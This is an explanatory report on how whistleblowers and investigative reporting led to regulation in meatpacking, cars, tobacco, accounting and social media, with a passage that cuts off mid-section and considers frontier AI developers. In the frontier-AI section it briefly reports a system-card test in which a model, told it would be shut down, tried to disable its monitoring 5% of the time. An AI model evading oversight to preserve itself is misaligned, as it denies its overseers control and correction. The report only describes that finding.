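# How whistleblowers and investigative reporting led to regulation in other industries, and whether the same can happen with frontier AI

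## Exposure, oversight and the cases compared

Regulation of American meatpacking, car making, tobacco, accounting and aircraft manufacture came after somebody made public what companies had kept to themselves. The source was sometimes an employee with copied documents and sometimes a reporter, a novelist or a court. Some of these revelations led Congress to pass a law within months, while others led to a scandal and a few prosecutions but no new law.

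*The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants, came out as a book in late February 1906. On 30 June that year, President Theodore Roosevelt signed a meat inspection law and a food and drug law. In October 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos, a blood-testing company, was running most of its tests on other firms' machines rather than on the device it had promoted. A jury later convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, but Congress passed no law tightening oversight of such tests in the ten years after the story.

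### Whistleblowers, exposure and formal oversight

A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation, or recently inside it, who reveals wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether or not that someone is a reporter. An exposure is the publication of information that a company or agency had kept from the public. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, became a whistleblower when she warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in a letter of 15 August 2001, which appears as an appendix to the U.S. Senate's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*. Her warning was not yet an exposure, because people outside Enron learned of the letter only after the company had gone bankrupt. An exposure can also happen without a whistleblower, through a reporter, a court or a victim. Sinclair, for example, never worked for the packing companies' management; he spent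 seven weeks around the stockyards in 1904 gathering material for a socialist newspaper.

Formal oversight means legal duties that a public body or a court enforces on companies. Voluntary promises by companies do not qualify. A law that only allows an agency to act is a borderline case. For example, the car-safety bill that President Lyndon Johnson's administration sent to Congress in 1966 let the government decide whether to set safety standards. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, Senator Abraham Ribicoff objected, and the Senate committee rewrote the bill to require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards by fixed dates.

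Such duties can come from a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, or from an agency rule, which is a binding regulation that a government agency writes under power given to it by statute. An enforcement action applies existing law to a particular company. On 27 June 2002, two days after the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed improprieties in its accounts, the SEC, the federal agency that polices the securities markets, announced a lawsuit against it. Enforcement can move this quickly because it needs no new statute or rule, but it binds only the defendant.

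An agency rule can cover a whole industry, but courts can strike it down if no statute authorizes it. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules limiting the sale and advertising of tobacco, especially to minors, on the theory that tobacco products were devices for delivering a drug. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2000. According to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court found that Congress had meant to keep tobacco out of the agency's jurisdiction, partly because an FDA with authority over tobacco would have had to ban it. Congress did not give the FDA that authority by statute until 2009, thirteen years after the original rules.

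### Four kinds of oversight

Laws that follow an exposure differ a good deal in how far they reach. To compare these cases, this report sorts what the laws do into four kinds. This is not a standard classification in law or political science.

1. Punishment under existing law: the SEC sued WorldCom under securities laws that predated the scandal.
2. A new duty to disclose: under the 2009 statute, tobacco companies must give the FDA detailed information about their ingredients.
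3. Outside checking of what is disclosed, by someone the company does not control: since 1906, government inspectors have examined animals and carcasses in meatpacking plants.
4. Power to stop or change the product: the 1966 car-safety law made the federal government set safety standards for all new cars.

A single statute can contain several of these. FDA's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, an overview of the 2009 statute, lists ingredient disclosure, factory inspections every two years and the authority to set limits on nicotine. Under the statute, the agency may not require nicotine levels of zero or ban whole classes of tobacco product.

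A duty to disclose can be very weak on its own. The first federal regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on the pack warning that smoking might be hazardous. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount that manufacturers had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, although their own research had confirmed the harm. They conclude that disclosure needs independent verification, because a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

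Verification takes money and staff, though. The USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's *100 Years Since the Federal Meat Inspection Act (FMIA)* counts 981 federal meat inspectors in 1906 and 2,290 a year later, when they were working in more than 700 establishments. The food and drug law that Roosevelt signed on the same day as the meat inspection law, by contrast, relied on accurate labelling and did not require anyone to approve a product before it went on sale. It let the government seize unlawful goods and prosecute the people responsible. So a law can include a power to stop a product and still leave the first check until after customers have bought it.

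### The usual order of events

Most of the cases follow roughly the same steps. Somebody obtains evidence, then decides whether to give it to a superior, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The company may retaliate against the whistleblower or reporter, for example with dismissal, a lawsuit or surveillance. If retaliation doesn't suppress the evidence, a public body may open an official investigation, and it can often demand documents and testimony that a reporter can't. A legislator then introduces a bill. If the bill passes, an agency has to implement it by hiring staff, writing rules and defending them in court.

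Real cases skip steps or repeat them. In the food and drug case, the bills came first. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 since 1879, and *Part I*, the FDA's history of its founding law, describes Sinclair's novel as the final push. The FDA tried to regulate tobacco before it had a statute to do so, lost in court and had to wait for Congress to pass one.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only after a second major accounting scandal came to light. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 had produced only a modest response in Congress, and the SEC Historical Society argues that if the scandals had ended there, the weaker of two competing bills would probably have become law. Then an internal auditor at WorldCom raised the alarm, the company disclosed its problems on 25 June 2002, and President George W. Bush signed the stronger one five weeks later. We can only guess what would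 have happened without WorldCom, and a falling stock market and approaching elections were also pushing Congress to act that summer.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of months, rounded, from each exposure to the law that followed. The last column describes what the new law added. No new law followed the Theranos exposure, so that entry describes how the authorities used existing laws.

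| Case | Exposure | Resulting law | Months | Known deaths or losses | Kind of oversight reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meatpacking | *The Jungle* published as a book, late February 1906 | Meat Inspection Act and Food and Drugs Act, 30 June 1906 | 4 | No reliable count | Disclosure on labels, outside checking, power to stop sales |
| Car safety | Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 30 November 1965 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 9 September 1966 | 9 | 49,000 US road deaths in 1965 | Disclosure of defects, power to change the product |
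| Tobacco | Brown & Williamson's internal documents, May 1994 | Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, 22 June 2009 | 181 | Over 400,000 US deaths a year | Disclosure, outside checking, power to change the product |
| Enron and WorldCom | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001; WorldCom's disclosure, 25 June 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | 8 from Enron, 1 from WorldCom | Enron: 25,000 jobs and $2 billion in pensions; WorldCom: over $180 billion in shareholder losses | Disclosure, outside checking |
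| Vioxx (a painkiller) | An FDA scientist's Senate testimony, 18 November 2004 | Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, 27 September 2007 | 34 | An estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra US cases of serious heart disease | Disclosure of trial results, power to change labels and conditions of sale |
| Facebook | First of the *Wall Street Journal*'s Facebook Files, 13 September 2021 | EU Digital Services Act, 19 October 2022; no comparable US federal law in the first four years | 13 (EU) | No agreed figure | Disclosure, outside checking (EU) |
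| Theranos | *Wall Street Journal* report, 15 October 2015 | None | – | Over $700 million raised from investors | Punishment under existing law |
| Boeing 737 MAX | *Seattle Times* report on the plane's safety analysis, 17 March 2019 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 27 December 2020 | 21 | 346 deaths in two crashes | Disclosure, outside checking |

Some of the starting dates are easy to fix. *Ralph Nader's "Unsafe at Any Speed" hits bookstores* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2010) gives the exact day for Nader's book. Others involve a choice. *The Jungle* had been running as a newspaper serial since February 1905, and counting from then makes the gap 16 months instead of four. For tobacco, the table starts in the month when, as *The Cigarette Papers* recounts, an anonymous source sent a box of 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San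 Francisco. Newspapers were already reporting on the company's documents that month. The first of the academic papers analysing them, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, appeared on 19 July 1995, and counting from then would shorten the wait of about fifteen years by 14 months. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before the Facebook leak, so the leak cannot have been the origin of that law.

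The figures for deaths and losses do not all measure the same thing. The 737 MAX figure counts the 346 people killed in two crashes. The 49,000 road deaths are a National Safety Council estimate for all fatal accidents in 1965, including those that no change in car design would have prevented. Manufacturers were quick to blame drivers and bad roads. (*Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (Johnson, 1966) rounds the number up to 50,000.) The tobacco figure is a congressional finding in the 2009 statute and covers all deaths from tobacco use. For Enron, the Levin Center adds $1.2 billion in lost retirement funds to the losses in the table.

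Even with these allowances, the scale of the harm does not seem to determine how quickly a law passes. Tobacco killed by far the most people of the eight cases and took the longest to regulate. Meatpacking had no reliable count of victims, and its law took four months.

A short gap between an exposure and a law also does not prove that the exposure caused the law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow scandals and tragedies. A rival account holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves. Because the table covers famous episodes and omits forgotten exposés, it cannot show how often an exposure leads to regulation. It is more useful for comparing what happened at each step.

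### Frontier AI developers and their safety claims

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse scientific data and hold a conversation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American examples, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese ones. These companies publish safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous a product is or how well it is controlled. Many have issued safety frameworks, which set thresholds and commit the developer to particular precautions if a model crosses them. Developers also publish system cards, which report test results for a given model. OpenAI's card for its o1 model described a test in which the model was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Outsiders will have trouble checking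 a number like that, because the developer chooses which tests to run and what to publish, and knows far more than anyone else about how it built the model. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored on average 34% for openness about training data, 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. The scores drew on reports that the developers had submitted themselves.

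Comparing these companies with cigarette makers has limits. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw on the histories of tobacco and oil, say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They also point to differences that make the AI case harder. A person can decide not to smoke, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on a whole society. Governments may also have much less time than they had with cars. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959. The question is what turned exposure into lasting formal oversight in the industries where that happened, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI.

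## Obtaining documents that show what a company knew: tobacco

By 1994 the danger of smoking was well known. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that cigarettes contributed to deaths from certain diseases, and in 1988 that nicotine was addictive. But outsiders lacked proof of what the manufacturers had known and when. Without that proof, smokers who sued kept losing. According to *Stealing the Truth* (Pringle, 1996), the companies had faced more than 1,000 lawsuits in 40 years and had never paid any damages.

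### Merrell Williams and the box from "Mr. Butts"

Merrell Williams had a doctorate in theatre and had worked on and off as a drama teacher, bartender and car salesman. In 1988 he took a $9-an-hour job as a paralegal at Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. According to Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, the firm wanted its paralegals to search the company's records for papers that could hurt the company in court.

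Williams started by making notes and hiding them in his socks. Later he took documents out at lunchtime and copied them. The *Los Angeles Times* obituary *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72* (2013) describes a slit in the lining of his overcoat, an old corset under his shirt and a bag of potato chips that he opened on the way out to cover the rustling. When the firm laid him off in 1992, he took one last stack of documents with him.

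Finding someone to take the papers was harder. In 1990 Williams approached an anti-tobacco law professor and a well-known journalist, but Pringle reports that both backed away because they expected the company to sue. In 1993, after heart surgery, Williams returned a box of documents through his lawyer, kept copies, and proposed a settlement of $750,000 for himself and $1.75 million for his children. Brown & Williamson refused and obtained a court order barring him from discussing the papers even with his own lawyer.

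The next year he moved to Mississippi and gave a set to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who was preparing a claim against the industry. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew the papers to Washington and handed them to Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee investigating smoking.

On 12 May 1994, the box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz in San Francisco. The return address named "Mr. Butts", a comic-strip character who talks children into smoking. A week later, ABC broadcast the first national television report on the documents. Glantz appeared in it, but the network did not identify him as its source. In *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, Glantz (2025) explains that he wanted time to write about the papers before dealing with lawsuits.

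### How the university won the right to publish

Glantz's office was very small, so he moved the box to the university library. The library could admit only one reader at a time, and a queue formed. Its deputy director decided to scan the papers onto a CD-ROM and later put them on the web. These decisions turned out to matter a great deal, but "The Cigarette Papers", an article in *The Nation* with the same title as Glantz's later book, describes them as practical choices that nobody had planned as a legal defence.

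Brown & Williamson learned in January 1995 that the library had the documents. Its lawyers demanded that the library return them, end public access and hand over a list of everyone who had read them. When the library refused, the company sued. It also sent private investigators to watch people going in and out of the reading room.

The company still had the originals in its files, which weakened its argument that the papers were stolen property. It was really asking a court to stop a library from publishing information, which lawyers call prior restraint. American courts have rarely allowed this since 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The university would have had a considerably weaker case if the box had stayed in Glantz's office.

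A San Francisco court ruled for the university on 25 May 1995, an appeal court declined to intervene on 23 June, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June, according to CDC's *Tobacco Industry Documents*. The library began posting the documents within a day.

Commercial publishers were more cautious, and more than two dozen turned down the book that Glantz wrote with four colleagues. An editor at one small press said ten lawyers in a row had predicted a lawsuit. CBS had already held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former research chief. The University of California Press took the book, partly because the university had shown it would defend a case. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) accepted five articles after sending them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three.

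### What the papers showed

In April 1994, a few weeks before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Waxman's subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The papers Williams copied included a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel at the time, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

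The JAMA articles of July 1995 showed that the memo was part of a longer record. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) found that, from 1962 to 1984, staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, consistently treated nicotine as the reason people smoked. It found little sign that either company had studied nicotine's taste or flavour, which makes it harder to argue that nicotine was in the product for flavour. A companion article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), found that lawyers helped choose which outside scientists the industry funded, and that scientific merit counted for little.

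Company lawyers had steered scientists away from certain subjects. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* also argues that a company that truly doubted the link between smoking and disease would have had no reason to fear new research. This is persuasive but not conclusive, since even a company with real doubts might worry about how a jury would interpret one bad result.

Yeaman's memo showed that a senior officer of Brown & Williamson had accepted in private that nicotine was addictive, which the industry denied in public for the next three decades. The papers did not prove that the seven executives had lied, because the executives had testified about their own beliefs, and Yeaman was a different person writing 31 years earlier at one of the seven companies. The manufacturers also defined addiction in a way that excluded nicotine, which in their view caused neither intoxication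 nor physical dependence.

### Discovery in the Minnesota case

Proof of knowledge mattered in the smokers' lawsuits because a manufacturer was liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes a case against R.J. Reynolds that went to trial in 1960. The jury found for the company, and an appeal court agreed that a manufacturer is not liable for risks that could not have been known. The plaintiffs did not have a 1953 survey from Reynolds's files, in which Claude Teague, a company scientist, wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

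In 1970 David Hardy, a lawyer who had long represented the industry, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that evidence that the company knew smoking was dangerous could come close to proving a smoker's case. It could also support punitive damages, which a court adds to punish wilful or reckless conduct.

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. They built the case around discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. The companies resisted for years. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, the judge noted that a Brown & Williamson lawyer had repeatedly told an executive not to answer questions about how the company had searched its files. The companies eventually produced about 35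 million pages.

The hardest fight was over lawyer-client privilege, which lets clients keep their communications with lawyers secret. The companies had passed scientific research through their legal departments and claimed it was privileged. Minnesota's lawyers argued that scientific findings do not become legal advice when they are sent to a lawyer. They also relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. The trial court found enough initial evidence of fraud to apply the exception.

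In April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to halt the release of some 39,000 of these documents, and Minnesota's lawyers started using them in court the following week. Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* describes one of the first, a memo explaining that Reynolds "invalidated" about 15 research reports a year, some for misreading data. The memo suggested that authors could instead rewrite passages that seemed objectionable. Nothing in court that day indicated that the companies had removed reports from their files.

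The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. The companies agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million. They also had to put the documents in two public depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. Later that year, 46 other states signed the $206 billion Master Settlement Agreement with the major manufacturers. Florida, Mississippi and Texas had settled separately. According to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*, the agreement also banned billboards and cartoon advertising and required the companies to publish their documents online.

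The federal government brought its own civil case. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the leading companies had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act by misleading the public for years about the hazards of smoking. Her ruling extended the duty to publish litigation documents until 2021. UCSF (2011) reported that four companies had agreed that year to pay a total of $6.9 million to improve public access to the documents.

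### Choosing between a leak and discovery

Williams spent about four years copying a few thousand pages from one company. Minnesota also took nearly four years, but through court-backed discovery it obtained thousands of times as many pages, from the whole industry. Discovery is available only to someone who has a lawsuit that a judge will allow to proceed and enough money to keep going. Reynolds had beaten earlier plaintiffs by exhausting them, and one of its lawyers, paraphrasing General Patton, boasted in a 1988 memo that the company won by making the other side spend all its money.

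The leak also made discovery easier. Cummings and Pollay credit the 1995 articles and the book with helping later plaintiffs obtain more documents. A lawyer who already has one incriminating memo knows which files to ask for and can show a judge why they matter.

A small selection of documents is quick to read, but the company can call it biased. Brown & Williamson argued that the papers Williams took were a biased set that distorted its record. A full archive largely answers that objection, because other researchers can look for documents that a critic left out, but it is very hard to use. The Minnesota papers were at first available only on paper in a warehouse, and it took about a dozen federal research grants and a $15 million donation for a permanent electronic library before scholars could use them well. *Open doorway to truth* puts the total released under the Minnesota and Master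 settlements at about 70 million pages.

Anyone who publishes leaked papers must also show that they are genuine. In this case the company largely confirmed that itself by demanding the papers back as its property, but other publishers can't count on a company doing so. Glantz and his colleagues also drew on papers that weren't in the box, which they obtained from Congress and a former British American Tobacco officer. Documents obtained through discovery mostly avoid the problem because the company hands them over itself.

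Both routes can fail:

- **The source can lose credibility.** Scruggs bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailing boat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. Both men denied that this was payment for the documents, but it gave Brown & Williamson's lawyers an obvious line of attack. The case survived largely because the memos did not depend on Williams's word.
- **A court can silence the source.** If Williams had obeyed the 1993 order and kept no copies, the papers would have stayed secret until someone else obtained them.
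- **Companies can destroy documents before anyone asks for them.** A Department of Justice court filing describes British American Tobacco's concern in the mid-1980s that opponents would use its research papers in court. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study that used about 1,000 of the released documents, treats its own findings as conservative because of the industry's history of destroying records.
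- **Secrecy can survive the lawsuit.** In earlier cases the companies obtained confidentiality orders, so each new plaintiff had to start again. Even now, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*, six collections list papers that the companies withheld as privileged.

Breaking privilege also has drawbacks. McDermott describes the tobacco cases as a sustained attack on protections that all clients rely on, and recalls the Supreme Court's warning that legal advice would suffer if lawyers could not keep their thoughts private. The crime-fraud exception is narrower than that complaint suggests, because a judge must first find evidence of wrongdoing. But a company that expects to lose its privilege may still write less down.

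### Intent and the FDA's authority

Evidence of what the companies knew also offered the FDA a way to regulate cigarettes without a new law. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 covers drugs and devices, and its definitions include products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine clearly affects the body, but it was difficult to show that the manufacturers intended it to.

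For decades the FDA had said that it could not show this. Cigarette companies made no health claims and sold their product for pleasure, and the agency looked mainly to a seller's claims as evidence of intent. Its own regulations, however, also allowed it to infer intent from the circumstances in which a product was sold. In 1996 it gave three reasons for finding that the companies intended nicotine's effects:

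1. The effects were so well known that any manufacturer would foresee them.
2. Consumers used tobacco mostly or almost entirely to get those effects.
3. The companies' own statements, research and actions revealed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

Only the third depended on inside information. The JAMA articles were most useful here because *Nicotine and addiction* had concluded, in words close to the statute's, that Brown & Williamson and its parent intended nicotine to affect the function of the body.

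It is hard to say how far the leak caused the rule. Cummings and Pollay report that President Bill Clinton said the published summaries influenced his decision to go ahead. But the FDA published its proposal on 11 August 1995, only three weeks after the JAMA articles, and it filled more than 470 pages of the government's official register, so officials must have started work long before the articles appeared. They also had documents from other companies, including a 1972 paper in which a Philip Morris scientist urged executives to think of a cigarette as a dispenser for a dose of nicotine.

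The final rule of August 1996 banned free samples, most vending machines and sales to anyone under 18. It limited most print advertising to black-and-white text and banned outdoor advertising near schools and playgrounds. The industry sued. A federal trial court upheld the FDA's authority to regulate tobacco but not its advertising limits. An appeals court then ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco.

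When the case reached the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Seth Waxman pointed out in the *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the companies were not challenging the findings behind the FDA's conclusion on intent. The companies argued instead that "intended" referred only to a seller's express claims.

The Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four on 21 March 2000. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, assumed without deciding that the agency was right about what "intended" meant. It ruled against the FDA because the Act requires products to be safe for their intended use, the agency itself had found cigarettes unsafe, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, quoted the companies' internal papers at length and thought them more than sufficient proof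 of intent. He also argued that the Act did not require the FDA to ban cigarettes if a ban would do more harm than regulation. The documents had answered the objection that the FDA itself had raised for decades, but the majority held that Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate tobacco.

### Why Philip Morris supported the 2009 Act

The remaining route was a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) records that bills similar to the one eventually enacted passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, but neither became law. More than 1,000 public health, faith and other organisations supported the enacted bill, as did the country's largest cigarette company.

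Philip Morris, one of the companies that sued the FDA, began to seek regulation in February 2000, a month before its side won in the Supreme Court. Its stated reasons included the lack of national manufacturing standards and unfair competition from counterfeit cigarettes. An executive at its parent company, quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, also expected support for the bill to strengthen its reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. Internal papers suggest that the change had begun earlier. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) cites a 1999 presentation in which Philip Morris staff called it desirable to work with regulators on some questions, even though the company was still fighting the FDA in court.

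Philip Morris's rivals saw a commercial motive for its support of the bill. Investor's Business Daily reported that in 2009 Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and Reynolds American about 28%. Limits on advertising and new products tend to favour the market leader, because competitors have fewer ways to win over its customers. A Reynolds spokesman called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Some public health specialists partly agreed. Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, quoted by Landman, called the bill a big gift to Philip Morris that protected existing cigarettes and made it harder to introduce products that might be less harmful.

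*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) goes further and treats an earlier version of the bill as a case of capture, in which an industry controls the law meant to regulate it. Barker compares Philip Morris with the nineteenth-century railroads, which accepted federal regulation once it looked inevitable and then worked to shape it. According to Barker, the company's representatives helped write legislation, and they publicly criticised two early bills while privately gathering support for them, to avoid appearing to dictate terms. The version he examined exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings and barred the FDA from raising the minimum buying age above 18. Barker also expected the new duties to overwhelm the agency, whose commissioner had warned in 2007 that it lacked the expertise.

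These were mostly predictions, and Reynolds had its own market share to defend. The company's gain also doesn't show that the public lost. David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it issued the 1996 rule, endorsed the bill as a significant advance for public health. But the bargaining helps explain why the Act did not let the agency remove nicotine altogether. Countries negotiating the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty instead agreed to Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's influence. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, credit the leaked and released documents with helping to start those talks and with Article 5.3.

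The 1998 settlements came only four years after the box reached Glantz. They produced money, advertising limits and the archive, but they bound only the companies that signed and gave no agency authority over what went into a cigarette. Congress passed the 2009 Act fifteen years after the box arrived. It covered the whole industry and gave the FDA that authority.

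## Choosing where to take the evidence: the Facebook Files

Merrell Williams struggled to find anyone who would take his documents, but Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, found many recipients for hers. In the autumn of 2021 her evidence went to a newspaper, a federal regulator, several state attorneys general, the US Senate, two legislatures in Europe and a group of competing news outlets. The results varied a great deal from one recipient to the next.

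Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. The company broke up her team after the 2020 election, and over the following months she used her phone to photograph internal documents on her computer screen. They included research reports, presentations and employee discussions, many of them on an internal network that staff far outside the relevant teams could access. Benton Institute's *Whistleblower's SEC Complaint* reports that she secretly copied tens of thousands of documents before leaving in 2021.

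Some of the documents Frances Haugen disclosed covered subjects she had never worked on, such as teenagers' mental health. A company spokesman later pointed this out to discredit her. The objection was weak because Facebook's own researchers had written the reports.

### What each recipient could do

Haugen first took the evidence to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporter Jeff Horwitz had been in touch with her since December 2020. The first article appeared on 13 September 2021. The newspaper could question other employees, put the findings to the company and reach a large audience, but it couldn't force Facebook to hand over anything more. It protected Haugen mainly by keeping her name secret. American law offers little protection to a private-sector employee who talks to reporters. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who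 had done so. Haugen also gave up control of the story, since editors chose the headlines and which documents to write about.

Her lawyers, from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, also filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, alleging that Facebook had misled investors in its filings, in testimony to Congress and in public statements. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) lists political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking among the subjects.

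No federal law required Facebook to make its product safe for teenagers, but securities law already prohibited a listed company from misleading investors on important matters, so Haugen could take evidence of harm to children to the SEC. Gizmodo noted, when Haugen's side filed two more complaints in February 2022, that this route also avoided the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech had shielded Facebook from much other action.

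The SEC can demand documents and sue, and it offered Haugen the best legal protection of any recipient of her evidence. Federal law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report to the SEC, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. However, the agency investigates in private, and a whistleblower has no say in whether it acts. Just Security suggested in October 2021 that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress. Over the next four years, the SEC announced no case based on Haugen's complaints.

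On 3 October Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and executives, and its members can write legislation. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to Congress, but Haugen wanted to discuss more than that. According to Just Security, the senators concentrated on harm to children, although the complaints covered much more.

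Haugen then gave evidence in London on 25 October to a committee examining the British government's draft Online Safety Bill, and on 8 November to a European Parliament committee. Both legislatures were still writing laws that would apply to Facebook, so their members could change the text. Parliamentary privilege stops British courts from using evidence against the witness who gave it, but neither legislature could shield her from a lawsuit in the United States. She had no control over which of her recommended changes members adopted.

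The last recipient was a group of 17 American news organisations, which began publishing in late October. They worked from redacted copies of the documents that Frances Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress. With more reporters, they covered more subjects, including Facebook's weak moderation of posts in languages other than English. But the *Journal* lost its exclusive, and dozens of overlapping articles came out within a few days, making it hard for readers to tell which findings were most important.

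### One in three teenage girls

The best-known finding concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. The *Journal* quoted a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The survey behind the slide did not measure the share of all teenage girls affected, though many people read the figure that way.

*Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook's commentary on the slides, explains how the survey worked. Researchers asked Instagram users in six countries about hard experiences such as loneliness or unhappiness with their bodies. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had had a given experience in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. Those who answered yes at least once then answered further questions about one of those experiences. They rated Instagram's effect on a five-point scale from "a lot better" to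 "a lot worse", and the researchers reduced these ratings to better, worse or no impact.

Only girls who had already reported a body image problem were therefore asked whether Instagram had made it worse. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, gives the other answers: 22% of these girls said Instagram had made them feel better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. The remaining 32% or so said it had made the problem worse.

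Fewer than 150 girls answered the question, so the headline figure represents fewer than 50 of them. Even with a random sample of 150, the usual margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 25% to 40%. This sample was not random, so the uncertainty is larger.

Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, correctly objected that the *Journal* had not made clear which girls the figure described, and that the survey could not show cause and effect. In its notes on a second set of slides, Facebook added that the underlying survey covered only Instagram users, so it could not compare them with teenagers who did not use the app. Michigan Public (2021) quoted an outside researcher, Candice Odgers, who said that large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had mostly found no correlation with well-being.

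Raychoudhury's other argument was weaker. She pointed out that on 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Of those who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said Instagram had made things better and 13% said it had made them worse. But if the survey was too weak to show that Instagram harms girls, it was also too weak to show that Instagram helps them.

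A similar dispute arose over suicidal thoughts. The *Journal* reported that, among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that those who did so made up about 1% of everyone surveyed. Both can be right, because the *Journal*'s percentages are only of teenagers who had suicidal thoughts. Facebook's 1% is of all 2,605 respondents, or about 26 people.

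The slide does support the narrower claim that, among girls who were already unhappy with their bodies, more thought Instagram worsened this feeling than thought it improved it. Facebook's staff had reported this internally by November 2019. In May 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021), Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Facebook had not made the research public, so outsiders could not check his remark against it. The company released the two sets of slides on 29 September, and Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity* reports that it did so only after the *Journal* warned that the newspaper was about to publish them.

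The slide is better evidence of what Facebook had been told than of Instagram's effect on girls. It is much weaker evidence than Addison Yeaman's memo on nicotine, because it recorded only the opinions of a small group of users.

### Europe and Britain already had drafts

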